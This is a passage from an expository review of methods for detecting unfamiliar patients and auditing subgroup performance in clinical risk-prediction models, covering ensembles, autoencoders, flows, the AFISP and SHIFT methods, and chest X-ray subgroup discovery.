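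Disagreement within an ensemble is meant to separate the two situations. Networks that start from different random weights should give similar answers where there is plenty of training data, and may diverge where there is little. Consider five networks and two patients:

| | Five predicted risks | Entropy of the average | Standard deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
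| Patient B | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 1 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The networks all give patient A roughly even odds, which may accurately summarise many similar patients. Their predictions for patient B differ from one another. Only the last two columns distinguish the two cases.

### Scores based on the patient's features

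Other scores ignore the predicted risk and measure how unusual the patient's features are.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each patient's features into a few numbers and then reconstructs the features from them. Ulmer and colleagues compressed 588 features into 15 numbers. Accurate reconstruction is possible only if the features follow regular patterns, so the reconstruction error should be larger for patients who break the patterns in the training data. In the earlier example of two groups with equal averages, heart rate and blood pressure rise together in group A and move in opposite directions in group B. If both measurements are rescaled to +1 and −1, a simple autoencoder trained on group A needs only one number per patient. It reconstructs group A perfectly but turns a group B patient at (+1, −1) into (0, 0). Reconstruction error can therefore detect a difference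 that Welch's t-test misses.

Density models estimate how common a combination of features is in the training data. One of them, the normalising flow, learns reversible steps that transform the training data into a standard normal distribution. For a single feature, the density of a value x is

log p(x) = log φ(z) + log |dz/dx|

where z is the transformed value, φ is the standard normal density, and the last term corrects for stretching. If adult heart rates were normally distributed with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 15, the transformation would be z = (x − 85)/15. A newborn's rate of 145 would give z = 4, where the density is about 1/3,000 of its peak. Flows combine many more complicated steps, so they can also fit lopsided distributions.

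A third approach measures the distance to the training data, for example to the patient's nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. For two rescaled features a and b with correlation r,

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, a patient at (1, 1) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0 from the centre and a patient at (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5, although their ordinary distances are equal. Researchers often calculate Mahalanobis distances from the values inside the prediction network instead of the raw features.

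### Weak detection in MIMIC-III

Meijerink and colleagues compared the first two approaches by withholding one group at a time from MIMIC-III. They calculated entropy from an ensemble of five neural networks, from several logistic regressions trained on resampled patients, and from Monte Carlo dropout. They compared these entropies with the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, which compresses each patient's data into a probability distribution.

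The autoencoder's detection AUROC was above 0.5 for every group. The AUROC for the entropy scores was close to 0.5 for most groups, although the scores detected emergency admissions. It was below 0.5 for elective patients, so the models were more confident about elective patients than about the kinds of patient they were trained on. The autoencoder had no clear advantage over the entropy scores for withheld diseases.

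Entropy may have separated the two admission types by risk rather than by familiarity. Only 3.4% of elective patients died, compared with 14.8% of emergency patients. A model that correctly predicts very low risks for elective patients also gives them low entropy, whether or not its training data included such patients.

Ulmer and colleagues tested more methods and found weaker detection. Newborns were the only MIMIC-III group that the models could distinguish from ordinary patients. The autoencoder and a simple density model also failed on the other groups, though they did not fall as far below chance on elective patients. Elective patients differed on a large share of features, so such differences do not guarantee detection.

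The two studies' results differ for emergency patients, whom Ulmer and colleagues' models detected barely better than chance. Both studies used MIMIC-III cohorts with the same size and death rate, so the difference probably comes from the modelling. Meijerink and colleagues used 17 clinical variables instead of 14 and gave deaths extra weight during training, which changes the predicted risks and therefore the entropy. A hospital can't assume a published detection result will hold for its own version of a model.

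### Multiplying a feature by up to 10,000

Patient groups overlap, so poor detection might only mean there was little to detect. Ulmer and colleagues therefore also tested data that were plainly wrong. They picked a feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and checked whether uncertainty was higher than on the original data. They repeated this for 100 features.

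For most models, detection got worse as the values became more extreme, falling far below chance. The exceptions were the autoencoder, the simple density model, the anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop. Meijerink and colleagues had found the same contrast between their ensembles and their autoencoder.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the test on newer data with factors of up to 1,000. The table gives some of their detection AUROCs for eICU. A residual network is a neural network with shortcuts between its layers. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate the features to one another.

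| Score | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability, standard network | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Maximum class probability, residual network | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Maximum class probability, transformer | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance, residual network | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

### Why confidence grows far from the data

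Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, give a geometric explanation. It applies to networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The argument has three steps:

1. For any patient, some units are on and the others are off. While that pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to a linear formula.
2. There are finitely many patterns, and each one covers a convex region, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it. If one feature keeps growing while the others stay fixed, the patient moves along a straight line. The line can't leave a region and come back, so it eventually enters a last region and stays there.
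3. In that last region the log-odds of death rise or fall at a constant rate. Unless the feature has no effect there, the predicted risk approaches 100% or 0%.

Suppose the log-odds in the last region are −2 + 0.8x. A patient with x = 1 has a risk of 23% and an entropy of 0.78. Multiplying x by 10 raises the risk to 99.8% and lowers the entropy to 0.03. Multiplying it by 100 leaves almost no uncertainty. Logistic regression behaves the same way because it uses a single linear formula everywhere.

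Ulmer and Cinà extend the result to ensembles and to Monte Carlo dropout. Each network's prediction settles at a fixed value, so the entropy of the average prediction, the variance between predictions and the mutual information settle too. The proof requires every feature to have some effect on every output in the last region. In their two-dimensional example, about 6% of the plotted points did not meet this condition.

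For an ensemble, the theorem shows that uncertainty stops changing far from the data, but that uncertainty need not be low. If all five networks settle at a risk of 100%, the entropy is 0 and the ensemble fails to recognise the patient as unfamiliar. If three settle at 100% and two at 0%, the entropy is 0.97 and the ensemble recognises the patient as unfamiliar. The anchored ensemble's training pushes its networks to differ, which may be why it did well in the scaling test. But its advantage was unreliable, as it did comparatively well at recognising eICU patients after training on MIMIC-III, but not at recognising MIMIC-III patients after training on eICU.

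Meijerink and colleagues point out that extrapolating can be reasonable. No patient has a body temperature of 100 °C, but if a model has learned that risk rises with temperature, an extreme risk is a sensible prediction. They add that software could deal with such values before they reach the model. A range check would catch a heart rate of 8,000.

The theorem also can't explain why models fail to recognise people with epilepsy, because it concerns values that grow without limit, and these patients' readings are mostly in the usual range. The models probably fail because these readings overlap with those of other patients.

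### Better detection in Amsterdam

Zadorozhny and colleagues had much better results at Amsterdam University Medical Center. Because of the earlier failures, they left out scores based on predicted risk and compared six methods that model the features. The best was usually a normalising flow:

- It had a detection AUROC above 0.90 for both 130 COVID-19 patients and 140 suspected cases. The two kinds of autoencoder and the simple density model exceeded 0.70 for the confirmed patients.
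- It reached 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure.
- After training on patients' last day in the unit, it separated them almost perfectly from patients who were still four or five days from discharge.

Ulmer and colleagues' autoencoder and density model also modelled the features but still failed on most groups, so that can't be the whole explanation. A flow is more flexible than either, which may have helped.

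The choice of groups probably mattered more. A patient on a ventilator differs physically from one who is about to go home. The Amsterdam features don't include ventilator status itself, but they do include the volume of each breath, the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes and a sedation score. Such measurements differ much less by sex or ethnicity.

The COVID-19 result needs more caution. Those patients came from the same intensive care unit, but their records came from a separate national collection set up during the pandemic. The public Amsterdam data end in 2016, so the comparison may also span several years of changes in equipment and practice. The flow detected suspected cases about as well as confirmed ones, although some suspected patients may not have had the disease. It may have been detecting severe lung disease or differences between the datasets. Scoring patients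 without COVID-19 from the newer collection would help distinguish these explanations.

Flows are also weak on categorical features, such as ward type. In a second version of the data, where 84 of 150 features were categorical, the flow did badly on patients who had died and had an autopsy, though there were only four of them. Speed is less of a problem, since the flow took under a tenth of a second to score a patient and about 24 seconds to calculate which features contributed most to the score. Staff would probably need that explanation to decide whether a flag reflected an unusual patient or a typing error.

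### A benchmark of 58 detectors

In a 2025 benchmark, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested whether newer methods had solved the problem of recognising unfamiliar patients. They compared seven methods that model the features and 17 that can be added to a trained prediction network. They tried each of the 17 on a standard network, a residual network and a transformer, which made 58 setups including the first seven. The data covered 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV.

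Telling the two datasets apart was nearly a solved problem. The best detection AUROC was 1.00 for models trained on eICU and 0.998 for models trained on MIMIC-IV. Maximum class probability still failed badly in one direction, with an AUROC of 0.13 for a standard network trained on MIMIC-IV. Groups within a dataset were much harder:

| Dataset | Training patients | OOD patients | Best detection AUROC |
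|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Over 70 | Everyone else | 0.52 |
| eICU | Women | Men | 0.55 |
| eICU | White | Everyone else | 0.61 |
| MIMIC-IV | Women | Men | 0.52 |
| MIMIC-IV | Over 70 | Everyone else | 0.57 |
| MIMIC-IV | Surgery on the day of admission | Other admission types | 0.63 |
| MIMIC-IV | Heart and vascular unit | Other first care units | 0.80 |

These figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because each is the best of 58 results and a hospital would have to choose its detector before knowing which would perform best. The best result for age in eICU is practically no better than chance. The result for first care unit fits the Amsterdam pattern, since patients in a heart and vascular unit share a type of illness and treatment. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that groups are harder to detect in eICU because its many hospitals make the training data more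 varied.

No single detector can be recommended from these results, although autoencoders were more consistent than the normalising flow. The flow was the best method for ethnicity in eICU and for telling eICU from MIMIC-IV, but its AUROC for first care unit was 0.32, so it usually rated patients from other units as more typical than new patients from the unit it was trained on. Flows were already known to make this mistake with images. Zadorozhny and colleagues had suggested that they would be less prone to it with tabular data, but this result is evidence against that.

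Among the detectors added to a prediction network, those that measured distance usually worked better than those that used the predicted probabilities. The transformer was less prone to overconfidence, and every detector added to it separated the two datasets better than chance. In a two-dimensional example, however, its confidence still rose in some directions away from the data. The transformer was the best of the three networks at predicting death, but the residual network with Mahalanobis distance was better at separating the datasets, so better predictions don't guarantee better detection of unfamiliar patients.

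### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, learn a general method of prediction from many tables. A hospital would give the model a table of past patients and their outcomes, called the context, and the model would predict outcomes for new patients without further training. Withheld-group tests could then take much less work, because researchers would only need to delete the group's rows from the context.

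Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied how these models respond to new sources of data, such as a person or region absent from the context. They wanted a detector to accept new sources and flag only new classes, meaning outcomes that never occur in the context. Existing detectors confused the two. On one table, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar sources and 0.76 for new classes, but only 0.51 for new sources with known classes, which the detector should accept.

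Standard evaluations hid the problem because random splits put the same sources in both the context and the test set. When Wu and colleagues used only new sources as in-distribution test cases, the detection AUROC of eight methods fell by 5 to 16 points. They therefore remove some known sources from the context, score them, and judge new cases against those scores. Across 14 tables, this gave a mean detection AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for a tuned nearest-neighbour distance and 0.57 for maximum class probability.

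Hospitals could use the same idea to learn what scores to expect from an ordinary new ward or clinic. But Wu and colleagues' definition of a case to accept is too broad for risk prediction. Every patient either dies or survives, so no patient belongs to an unknown class. A detector that followed the definition would therefore accept newborns, even though the adult-trained models in the earlier experiments often ranked newborns' risk worse than chance.

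Foundation models may also fail differently from ReLU networks. In Wu and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, predictions far from the context return to the overall frequency of each class. In intensive care, a very unfamiliar patient would get a risk of about 13%, with an entropy of 0.56. A familiar patient with a 40% risk would have an entropy of 0.97, so software that flagged patients by entropy would flag the familiar patient first. Real foundation models don't always follow this pattern, and on three tables TabPFN's confidence rose with distance from the context.

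Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026), in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, trained a foundation model called ICED on artificial tables whose exact densities they knew. Given a new table, ICED estimates how typical each row is without being fitted to it. On a general collection of anomaly-detection datasets, its mean detection AUROC was 0.88, against 0.87 for a nearest-neighbour method. The gap was wider (0.77 against 0.70) when the reference data already contained some unlabelled anomalies. Hospitals are closer to this second case, since their past records will usually include a few unusual patients.

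These datasets do not test clinical subgroups like those in MIMIC-III, and anomalies are often easier to spot than patients of a different age or ethnicity. ICED also learned from tables with 2 to 50 features and at most 2,000 reference rows, whereas Ulmer and colleagues' MIMIC-III experiments used 588 features and roughly 15,000 training stays.

### Whether an overlapping group should be flagged

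Many of the failures above may not be failures. Meijerink and colleagues argue, as Avati and colleagues do in their comparison of men and women, that a model's overconfidence about a new group may not matter if it predicts well for that group.

Overlap between the groups also limits how well any detector can perform. A novelty score learns only from the training group, so it can't be expected to beat an ideal classifier that has seen both groups. On the rough assumptions used earlier for the sexes in MIMIC-III, even that classifier might have an AUROC of 0.54. A detection AUROC near 0.5 for women would then be correct, but testing whether a detector can separate women from men would be unhelpful.

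Even a very accurate detector can be unhelpful. One that separates eICU patients from MIMIC patients almost perfectly could flag nearly every patient when a model is moved from one dataset to the other. Ulmer and colleagues' models still ranked patients well after such a move, so staff would have received constant unnecessary warnings.

The objection does not apply to emergency patients, because predictions for them got worse and Ulmer and colleagues' models gave almost no warning. A hospital also can't know in advance whether predictions will get worse for a new group, because it has no outcomes for those patients yet. That is a reason to accept some unnecessary flags, especially for patients as different as newborns.

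A more useful test of a score is whether predictions improve when the patients it flags are left out. Meijerink and colleagues ran this test on ordinary MIMIC-III patients. When deaths were given extra weight in training, removing the patients with the highest entropy raised the prediction AUROC, and ensembles gained more than single models. Removing the patients with the highest reconstruction error lowered it slightly, probably because extremely sick patients are rare, so the autoencoder reconstructs them poorly, but their high risk is easy to predict.

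Meijerink and colleagues therefore recommend ensembles for yes-or-no classification, where the software can withhold a prediction when the outcome is unclear. For risk prediction they lean towards the autoencoder, because a 50% risk can be a good answer and the doctor needs to know whether it is based on similar patients. They accept that the autoencoder will flag some of the sickest patients unnecessarily, since doctors can usually recognise those cases without a model.

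## Subgroup audits of finished models

A hospital that buys a prediction model usually can't retrain it without a chosen group of patients, but it can run the finished model on patients whose outcomes it knows and compare the results across groups. This audit needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so it works even when the vendor keeps everything else secret. But it is narrower than a withheld-group experiment, because a poor result shows only that the model works less well for a group, which may have been well represented in the training data.

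### Testing on three to eight scans

The simplest audits compare groups that researchers name in advance, such as men and women. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) did this in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* for two published models that use ultrasound scans to detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The models' developers trained SAMIL on TMED-2, a public dataset from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, and PanEcho on private data at Yale. Feeney and colleagues tested both models on TMED-2, which has 599 labelled scans and three ready-made test sets of 120 scans each.

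The table shows how well the models separated patients with any stenosis from patients with none. It gives the average AUROC with its 95% interval.

| Group | Scans per test set | SAMIL | PanEcho |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100–106 | 0.95 (0.87–1.00) | 0.89 (0.71–0.98) |
| Black | 4–5 | 0.52 (0.00–1.00) | 0.82 (0.00–1.00) |
| Asian | 6–7 | 0.87 (0.00–1.00) | 0.95 (0.00–1.00) |
| Latino | 3–8 | 0.61 (0.00–1.00) | 0.61 (0.00–1.00) |
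| Women | 46–54 | 0.98 (0.89–1.00) | 0.97 (0.81–1.00) |
| Men | 65–74 | 0.93 (0.80–0.99) | 0.91 (0.77–0.98) |

The audit can't show whether SAMIL works for Black patients. Its AUROC of 0.52 for them is close to chance, but the interval covers every possible value.

The intervals come from the bootstrap. Researchers draw patients at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a sample of the original size. Some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the AUROC on this sample, repeat the draw and calculation a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

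The bootstrap is unreliable with only four or five scans. PanEcho ranked the Black patients' scans perfectly in all three test sets, and resampling can't make a perfect ranking worse, yet the average AUROC over the resamples was 0.82 and the lower limit of the interval was zero. Some resamples must have contained only patients with stenosis or only patients without it, which leaves the AUROC undefined, and the calculation apparently counted those as zero. Discarding them would have given an interval of 1.00 to 1.00, which is no better, because a model that guesses at random will rank five patients perfectly one time in ten if two of them have no stenosis.

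The samples of men and women were larger, but the results were still unstable. When SAMIL sorted scans into three grades of severity, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each grade) was 89% for women and 60% for men in the first test set, but 71% for women and 76% for men in the second. The overall difference was not statistically significant, and Feeney and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to call either model valid for any of the sex, racial or ethnic groups. Other public heart-ultrasound datasets would not help much with the smallest groups, because American Indians and Pacific Islanders each make up less than 2% of patients in the datasets that record race.

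### Testing many groups at once

Researchers usually test a gap by comparing a group with everyone outside it, dividing the difference by its standard error and calculating a p-value. Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If 20 independent groups have no true gap, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 64%.

Several corrections exist, and they can give quite different answers. Suppose an audit of five groups produces p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400:

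- The Bonferroni correction compares each with 0.05/5 = 0.01 and flags one group.
- The Holm-Bonferroni method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It flags two.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false flags, flags four.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. Wrongly certifying that a model works for a group does more harm than wrongly flagging a group for investigation. They therefore limit the proportion of false flags, but require certificates to hold for every group at once. For certificates, they bootstrap the test set, record the largest error across groups in each resample (scaled for group size), and use the 95th percentile of those maximums to set the margins. Because every group is measured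 on the same resamples, the method accounts for overlap between groups, which Bonferroni ignores.

As with Welch's t-test, a very large dataset can make even a trivial gap statistically significant, so an auditor should decide beforehand what range of gaps to tolerate. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes a test of whether a group's gap falls outside such a range.

An audit that finds no gap is harder to interpret than one that does. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that there may be no gap, the audit may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small. The result looks the same in all three cases. They created artificial patients with 16 diseases, divided them in 15 ways (by income or insurance, for example) and counted how many diseases showed a significant gap for each division. This count had a rank correlation of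 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the test could reliably detect, so significance depended heavily on the test's power to detect a gap.

A report should give that smallest detectable gap beside every non-significant result. In the earlier example of 300 patients with 39 deaths, the standard error was 0.044, so a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC gap of about 0.12. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which looks for patients on whom different models disagree, also recommends that audits report statistical power and corrections for multiple testing along with the estimates.

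### Gaps that a perfect model would have

Even a large, well-measured performance gap between groups doesn't prove that the model is flawed. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible model generally performs unequally across them, however much data its developers have.

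A model that gives every patient exactly the right risk can still have a higher AUROC in one group than in another. For example, half the patients in group A might have a 10% risk of death and half a 50% risk, while in group B half have a 25% risk and half a 35% risk. Both groups have a death rate of 30%, but the model's AUROC is 0.74 in group A and 0.56 in group B. The AUROC is lower in group B because its patients' risks are more similar, and no model with the same information could rank them better.

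Differences in how common the outcome is affect error rates in a similar way. Suppose every patient has a true risk of death of either 10% or 40%, and the model predicts these risks correctly and raises an alarm for patients at 40%. In a group where a fifth of patients are at 40%, the alarm catches 50% of the deaths and goes off for 14% of the survivors. In a group where three-fifths are at 40%, it catches 86% of the deaths but goes off for 50% of the survivors.

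The groups in the echocardiogram audit differed in this way too. Only 18% of white patients' scans showed no stenosis, compared with 41% of Black patients' scans. Even a precisely measured gap between the groups would have needed further analysis.

Pfohl and colleagues propose comparing each group with the whole population, reweighted to match that group's mix of patients. Suppose a model is right about 90% of mild cases and 70% of severe ones. Mild cases make up 80% of all patients, so overall accuracy is 86%. In one group, only 40% of cases are mild, and reweighting the whole population to match lowers its accuracy to 78%. If the group's accuracy is also 78%, severity accounts for the whole gap. If it is 72%, six points of the gap remain unexplained.

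The auditor has to choose what to match patients on. Matching on features is the right check when patients with the same features have the same risk in every group. Matching on the outcome can explain a gap when a disease is more common in some groups but sick patients have similar features in all of them, and the model doesn't use group membership as an input. Matching on the predicted risk tests whether a given prediction, such as 20%, corresponds to the same actual risk in each group.

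These comparisons can also make a bad model look acceptable. If a model does poorly on severe cases because its training data contained few of them, it will do worse on a group with many severe cases, but matching on severity will make that gap disappear. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell a poor fit from unavoidable difficulty. It is even less useful for groups that hardly overlap with other patients. Matching the features of newborns, for example, would put almost all the weight on the newborns in the dataset, so the method would compare newborns with themselves and find no gap. Retraining the model with more patients from the group is a better way to find out whether a gap is avoidable.

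### AFISP: searching for the worst-served patients

The groups that auditors name in advance are often demographic, but the worst failures may occur in other groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited models that forecast the course of Alzheimer's disease as a range meant to contain the true value for a set share of patients. The ranges met that target overall but fell short for high-risk subgroups in 57 of 68 tests. In the main dataset, the failures were concentrated in groups defined by clinical risk. Shortfalls were smaller on average for demographic groups, but reached nine percentage points for people with little education.

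With dozens of diagnoses to combine, there are far too many clinical groups for anyone to list by hand. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, describe an algorithm called AFISP that searches for them. They applied it to a model that predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care. The model was their own version of an existing alert system. They trained it at one Johns Hopkins hospital and evaluated it on 60,998 patient encounters from five, where its AUROC was 0.986. The search then had four steps:

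1. **Find the worst-served patients.** The user chooses the features that can define a group, in this case 91 of them, including more than 80 diagnoses, age, sex and admission details. AFISP estimates the model's expected error for each combination and picks out the worst 50% of patients, the worst 20% and so on. The AUROC fell to 0.919 for the worst 5%.
2. **Choose a cutoff.** Subbaswamy and colleagues used 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler model. The worst 10% of patients fell below it.
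3. **Describe these patients.** A second algorithm learns short rules, with at most three features each, that separate the worst 10% from everyone else.
4. **Test each rule.** AFISP keeps a group if its AUROC is significantly below the cutoff after a Holm-Bonferroni correction, and if its average error exceeds that of other patients by at least 0.4 standard deviations.

Thirteen groups remained. The table lists five of them.

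| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Nonspecific lung disease, no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

An audit by age and sex would have missed all 13 of these groups. But they represent fewer than 13 separate problems, because eight of them involve nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure. In the published list, two groups of different sizes (310 and 1,468 patients) also have the same description, lung disease with low blood oxygen, so at least one description must be wrong.

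The p-values also look too small. Subbaswamy and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for every group, but the interval for lung disease without infection includes the cutoff of 0.944, which implies a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction. They may have treated the 100 bootstrap results as 100 independent observations, which would make the standard error ten times too small. Correcting this would not change the conclusion for the worst groups, which are far below the cutoff.

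Patients with anaemia and lung disease may also be harder to rank because the group excludes a ward's healthiest patients. To find out whether the gap could be reduced, Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained the model with increasing numbers of these patients while keeping the rest of the training data fixed. With 2,000 of them, the group's AUROC rose to about that of many other groups on the list, and the AUROC for all patients also improved. Part of the gap was therefore avoidable, although the group's AUROC remained well below 0.986. The extra patients came from the four hospitals that had supplied none of the original training data, so some of the gain may have come from learning how those hospitals keep records. Adding the same number of other patients from those hospitals instead would have separated the two effects.

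AFISP trades thoroughness for speed. An older program, Slice Finder, checked all 34,716 groups that one or two of the features could define and reported 748 with poor performance, too many for a person to review. In a simulation with one deliberately spoiled group, Slice Finder identified the group in 49 of 50 runs and AFISP in 43. (The published rates of 94.6% and 83.4% match these counts after a standard adjustment for small samples.) But the spoiled group made up a quarter of the simulated patients, and the largest real group AFISP found made up less than 5%. AFISP's success rate for rare groups could be much lower.

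### The worst group looks worse than it is

Researchers who search for the worst-performing group tend to pick one whose results were partly bad luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it may have happened when Spathis and Hyland ranked hospitals by their loss of AUROC. An ordinary confidence interval for the chosen group would be misleading, because it assumes that the researchers chose the group before seeing the results.

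AFISP is open to this problem because it found its groups and measured them on the same 60,998 encounters. Luck probably explains only part of the worst group's 0.13 shortfall against the cutoff. That group's standard error was about 0.015, so even if it was the unluckiest of 100,000 independent candidates, luck would account for about 0.07 of the shortfall. The results for the groups at 0.92 and 0.93 are much less secure, since luck could explain their entire shortfall.

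León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, estimate the exaggeration and subtract it. Their method is for clinical trials in which researchers search for patients whom a treatment harms or helps unusually. It keeps the list of candidate groups fixed and gives every patient a random weight, which shifts the results of all the groups together. It then reapplies the selection rule and records how far the newly selected group's result has moved in the direction the rule favors. The average over many repetitions measures how much the search exaggerates the selected group's result. The method also corrects for the estimate's own error in the group originally chosen. A better search algorithm wouldn't remove the bias, because it comes from choosing the most extreme result. An audit of a prediction model would need its own version of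 the calculation.

The margins that Cherian and Candès use for certificates are another solution. They hold for every group on the list at once, so they also hold for whichever group looks worst. The simplest solution is to search for the worst group in one set of patients and measure the model's performance for that group in another, though this leaves fewer patients for each step.

### SHIFT: testing for a loss between two hospitals

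Singh and colleagues build this split into SHIFT, their method for finding a subgroup whose errors increase by more than a set amount between two settings. SHIFT compares a group at a new hospital with the same kind of patients at the old one, so a group that was always hard to predict doesn't count as a loss in performance.

In the first stage, SHIFT asks whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered such a loss. It divides the change in a group's error rate into two parts:

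change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Z₀ and Z₁ are the model's expected errors for a patient with given features at the old and new hospitals, respectively. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the group's patients at those hospitals. The first part measures the effect of a change in the mix of patients, and the second measures the effect of a change in how features relate to outcomes.

Suppose 80% of a group's cases at the old hospital were mild, and the model was wrong about 10% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe ones, for an overall error rate of 14%. At the new hospital, only 40% of the group's cases are mild, which alone would raise the error rate to 22%. But the model is also now wrong about 40% of severe cases, so the actual rate is 28%. The change in case mix accounts for 8 points of the increase, and the model's higher error rate on severe cases accounts for the other 6.

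SHIFT uses one portion of the data to estimate where errors have increased and define a candidate subgroup. It then uses the rest to test whether that subgroup's loss exceeds the tolerance. The winner's curse can't affect this test because the second portion played no role in choosing the subgroup.

If the first stage finds a loss, the second looks for the cause. SHIFT tests whether a change in one variable, or a small set of variables, could alone have produced the losses in every subgroup. Reversing the logic of the first stage, it keeps a variable as a possible explanation when the test does not reject it. With little data, the test will reject almost nothing, so many variables that did not cause the losses will remain as possible explanations. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to decide which is the real cause.

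In one case study, Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts unplanned readmission from an academic hospital (7,468 records) to a safety-net hospital (6,515 records), which treats many patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The leading explanation for both kinds of change was the number of emergency department visits, but they found that these visits were counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the count, the loss from the different patient mix was no longer significant. The apparent problem with unfamiliar patients was partly a data error, and retraining the model would have been the wrong way to fix it.

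A negative result from SHIFT is weaker evidence than a positive one. In simulations with 8,000 records from each setting, SHIFT detected a harmed subgroup 94% of the time when the patient mix had changed, but only 56% of the time when the relationship between features and outcomes had changed. The two older tests that Singh and colleagues tried did worse in both cases.

### Discovered groups in chest X-rays

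AFISP defines groups by variables in the record, and SHIFT is designed mainly for such data. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, a study led by Alceu Bissoto, looks for groups in images instead. The audited model detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from Stanford. CLIP, a separate general-purpose image model, converts each X-ray into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts the X-rays into 15 groups using those numbers and the audited model's scores, but not the true diagnoses. The researchers formed the groups on 22,263 validation images and measured performance on 22,281 test images, so the performance gaps they report between groups are not exaggerated by searching and measuring on the same data.

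The next table compares these groups with 17 defined by metadata, such as sex, age, race, other diagnoses and the angle of the X-ray.

| | Discovered groups | Metadata groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223–4,354 | 711–18,894 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8–61% | 10–24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Sensitivity (share of enlarged hearts detected) | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
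| AUROC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |

The metadata range for AUROC is the one in the study's text, although its detailed results include two groups at 0.90 and 0.91.

The study concludes that discovered groups reveal larger gaps than metadata does. For AUROC, that conclusion depends on a single discovered group, A5, which scored 0.67. It was the only group, discovered or metadata-based, whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the remaining images. The other discovered groups range from 0.77 to 0.89, and smaller groups would vary somewhat more by chance anyway.

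A5 is also a peculiar group because its defining feature is the high scores the model gave its images. That is unsurprising, since the clustering algorithm uses those scores. The model classified almost all of the hearts as enlarged, so it detected 98% of the enlarged ones and correctly classified only 2% of the normal ones. Its accuracy was 61% because 61% of the hearts were enlarged. A perfectly calibrated model that gave each image a 61% probability would have had the same accuracy, and also a low AUROC, because patients with similar risks are hard to rank. An auditor would have to compare the model's predicted probabilities with that 61% to find out whether it is overconfident about A5.

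An earlier result on skin lesions has the same weakness. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a group of 738 lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which a model's accuracy was only 5%. The model was right on about 37 lesions, so it must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant. That is a serious failure, but the clustering again used the model's predictions, so it may simply have grouped its false alarms together.

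Errors in the diagnoses could create gaps too. The Stanford labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) found that two radiologists often disagreed with such labels. In one example from Boston, the software labelled a patient as having pneumonia although the radiologist reported nothing to suggest it. If such errors are more common in one group, a good model will appear to do worse in that group.

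### Groups without a clinical description

Doctors need to know which patients a performance gap affects before they can act on it. The chest X-ray study compared each discovered group with the available metadata and could describe some of the groups well. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices were most strongly linked to the groups, while sex and race mattered little. One group consisted largely of obese men, and the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it.

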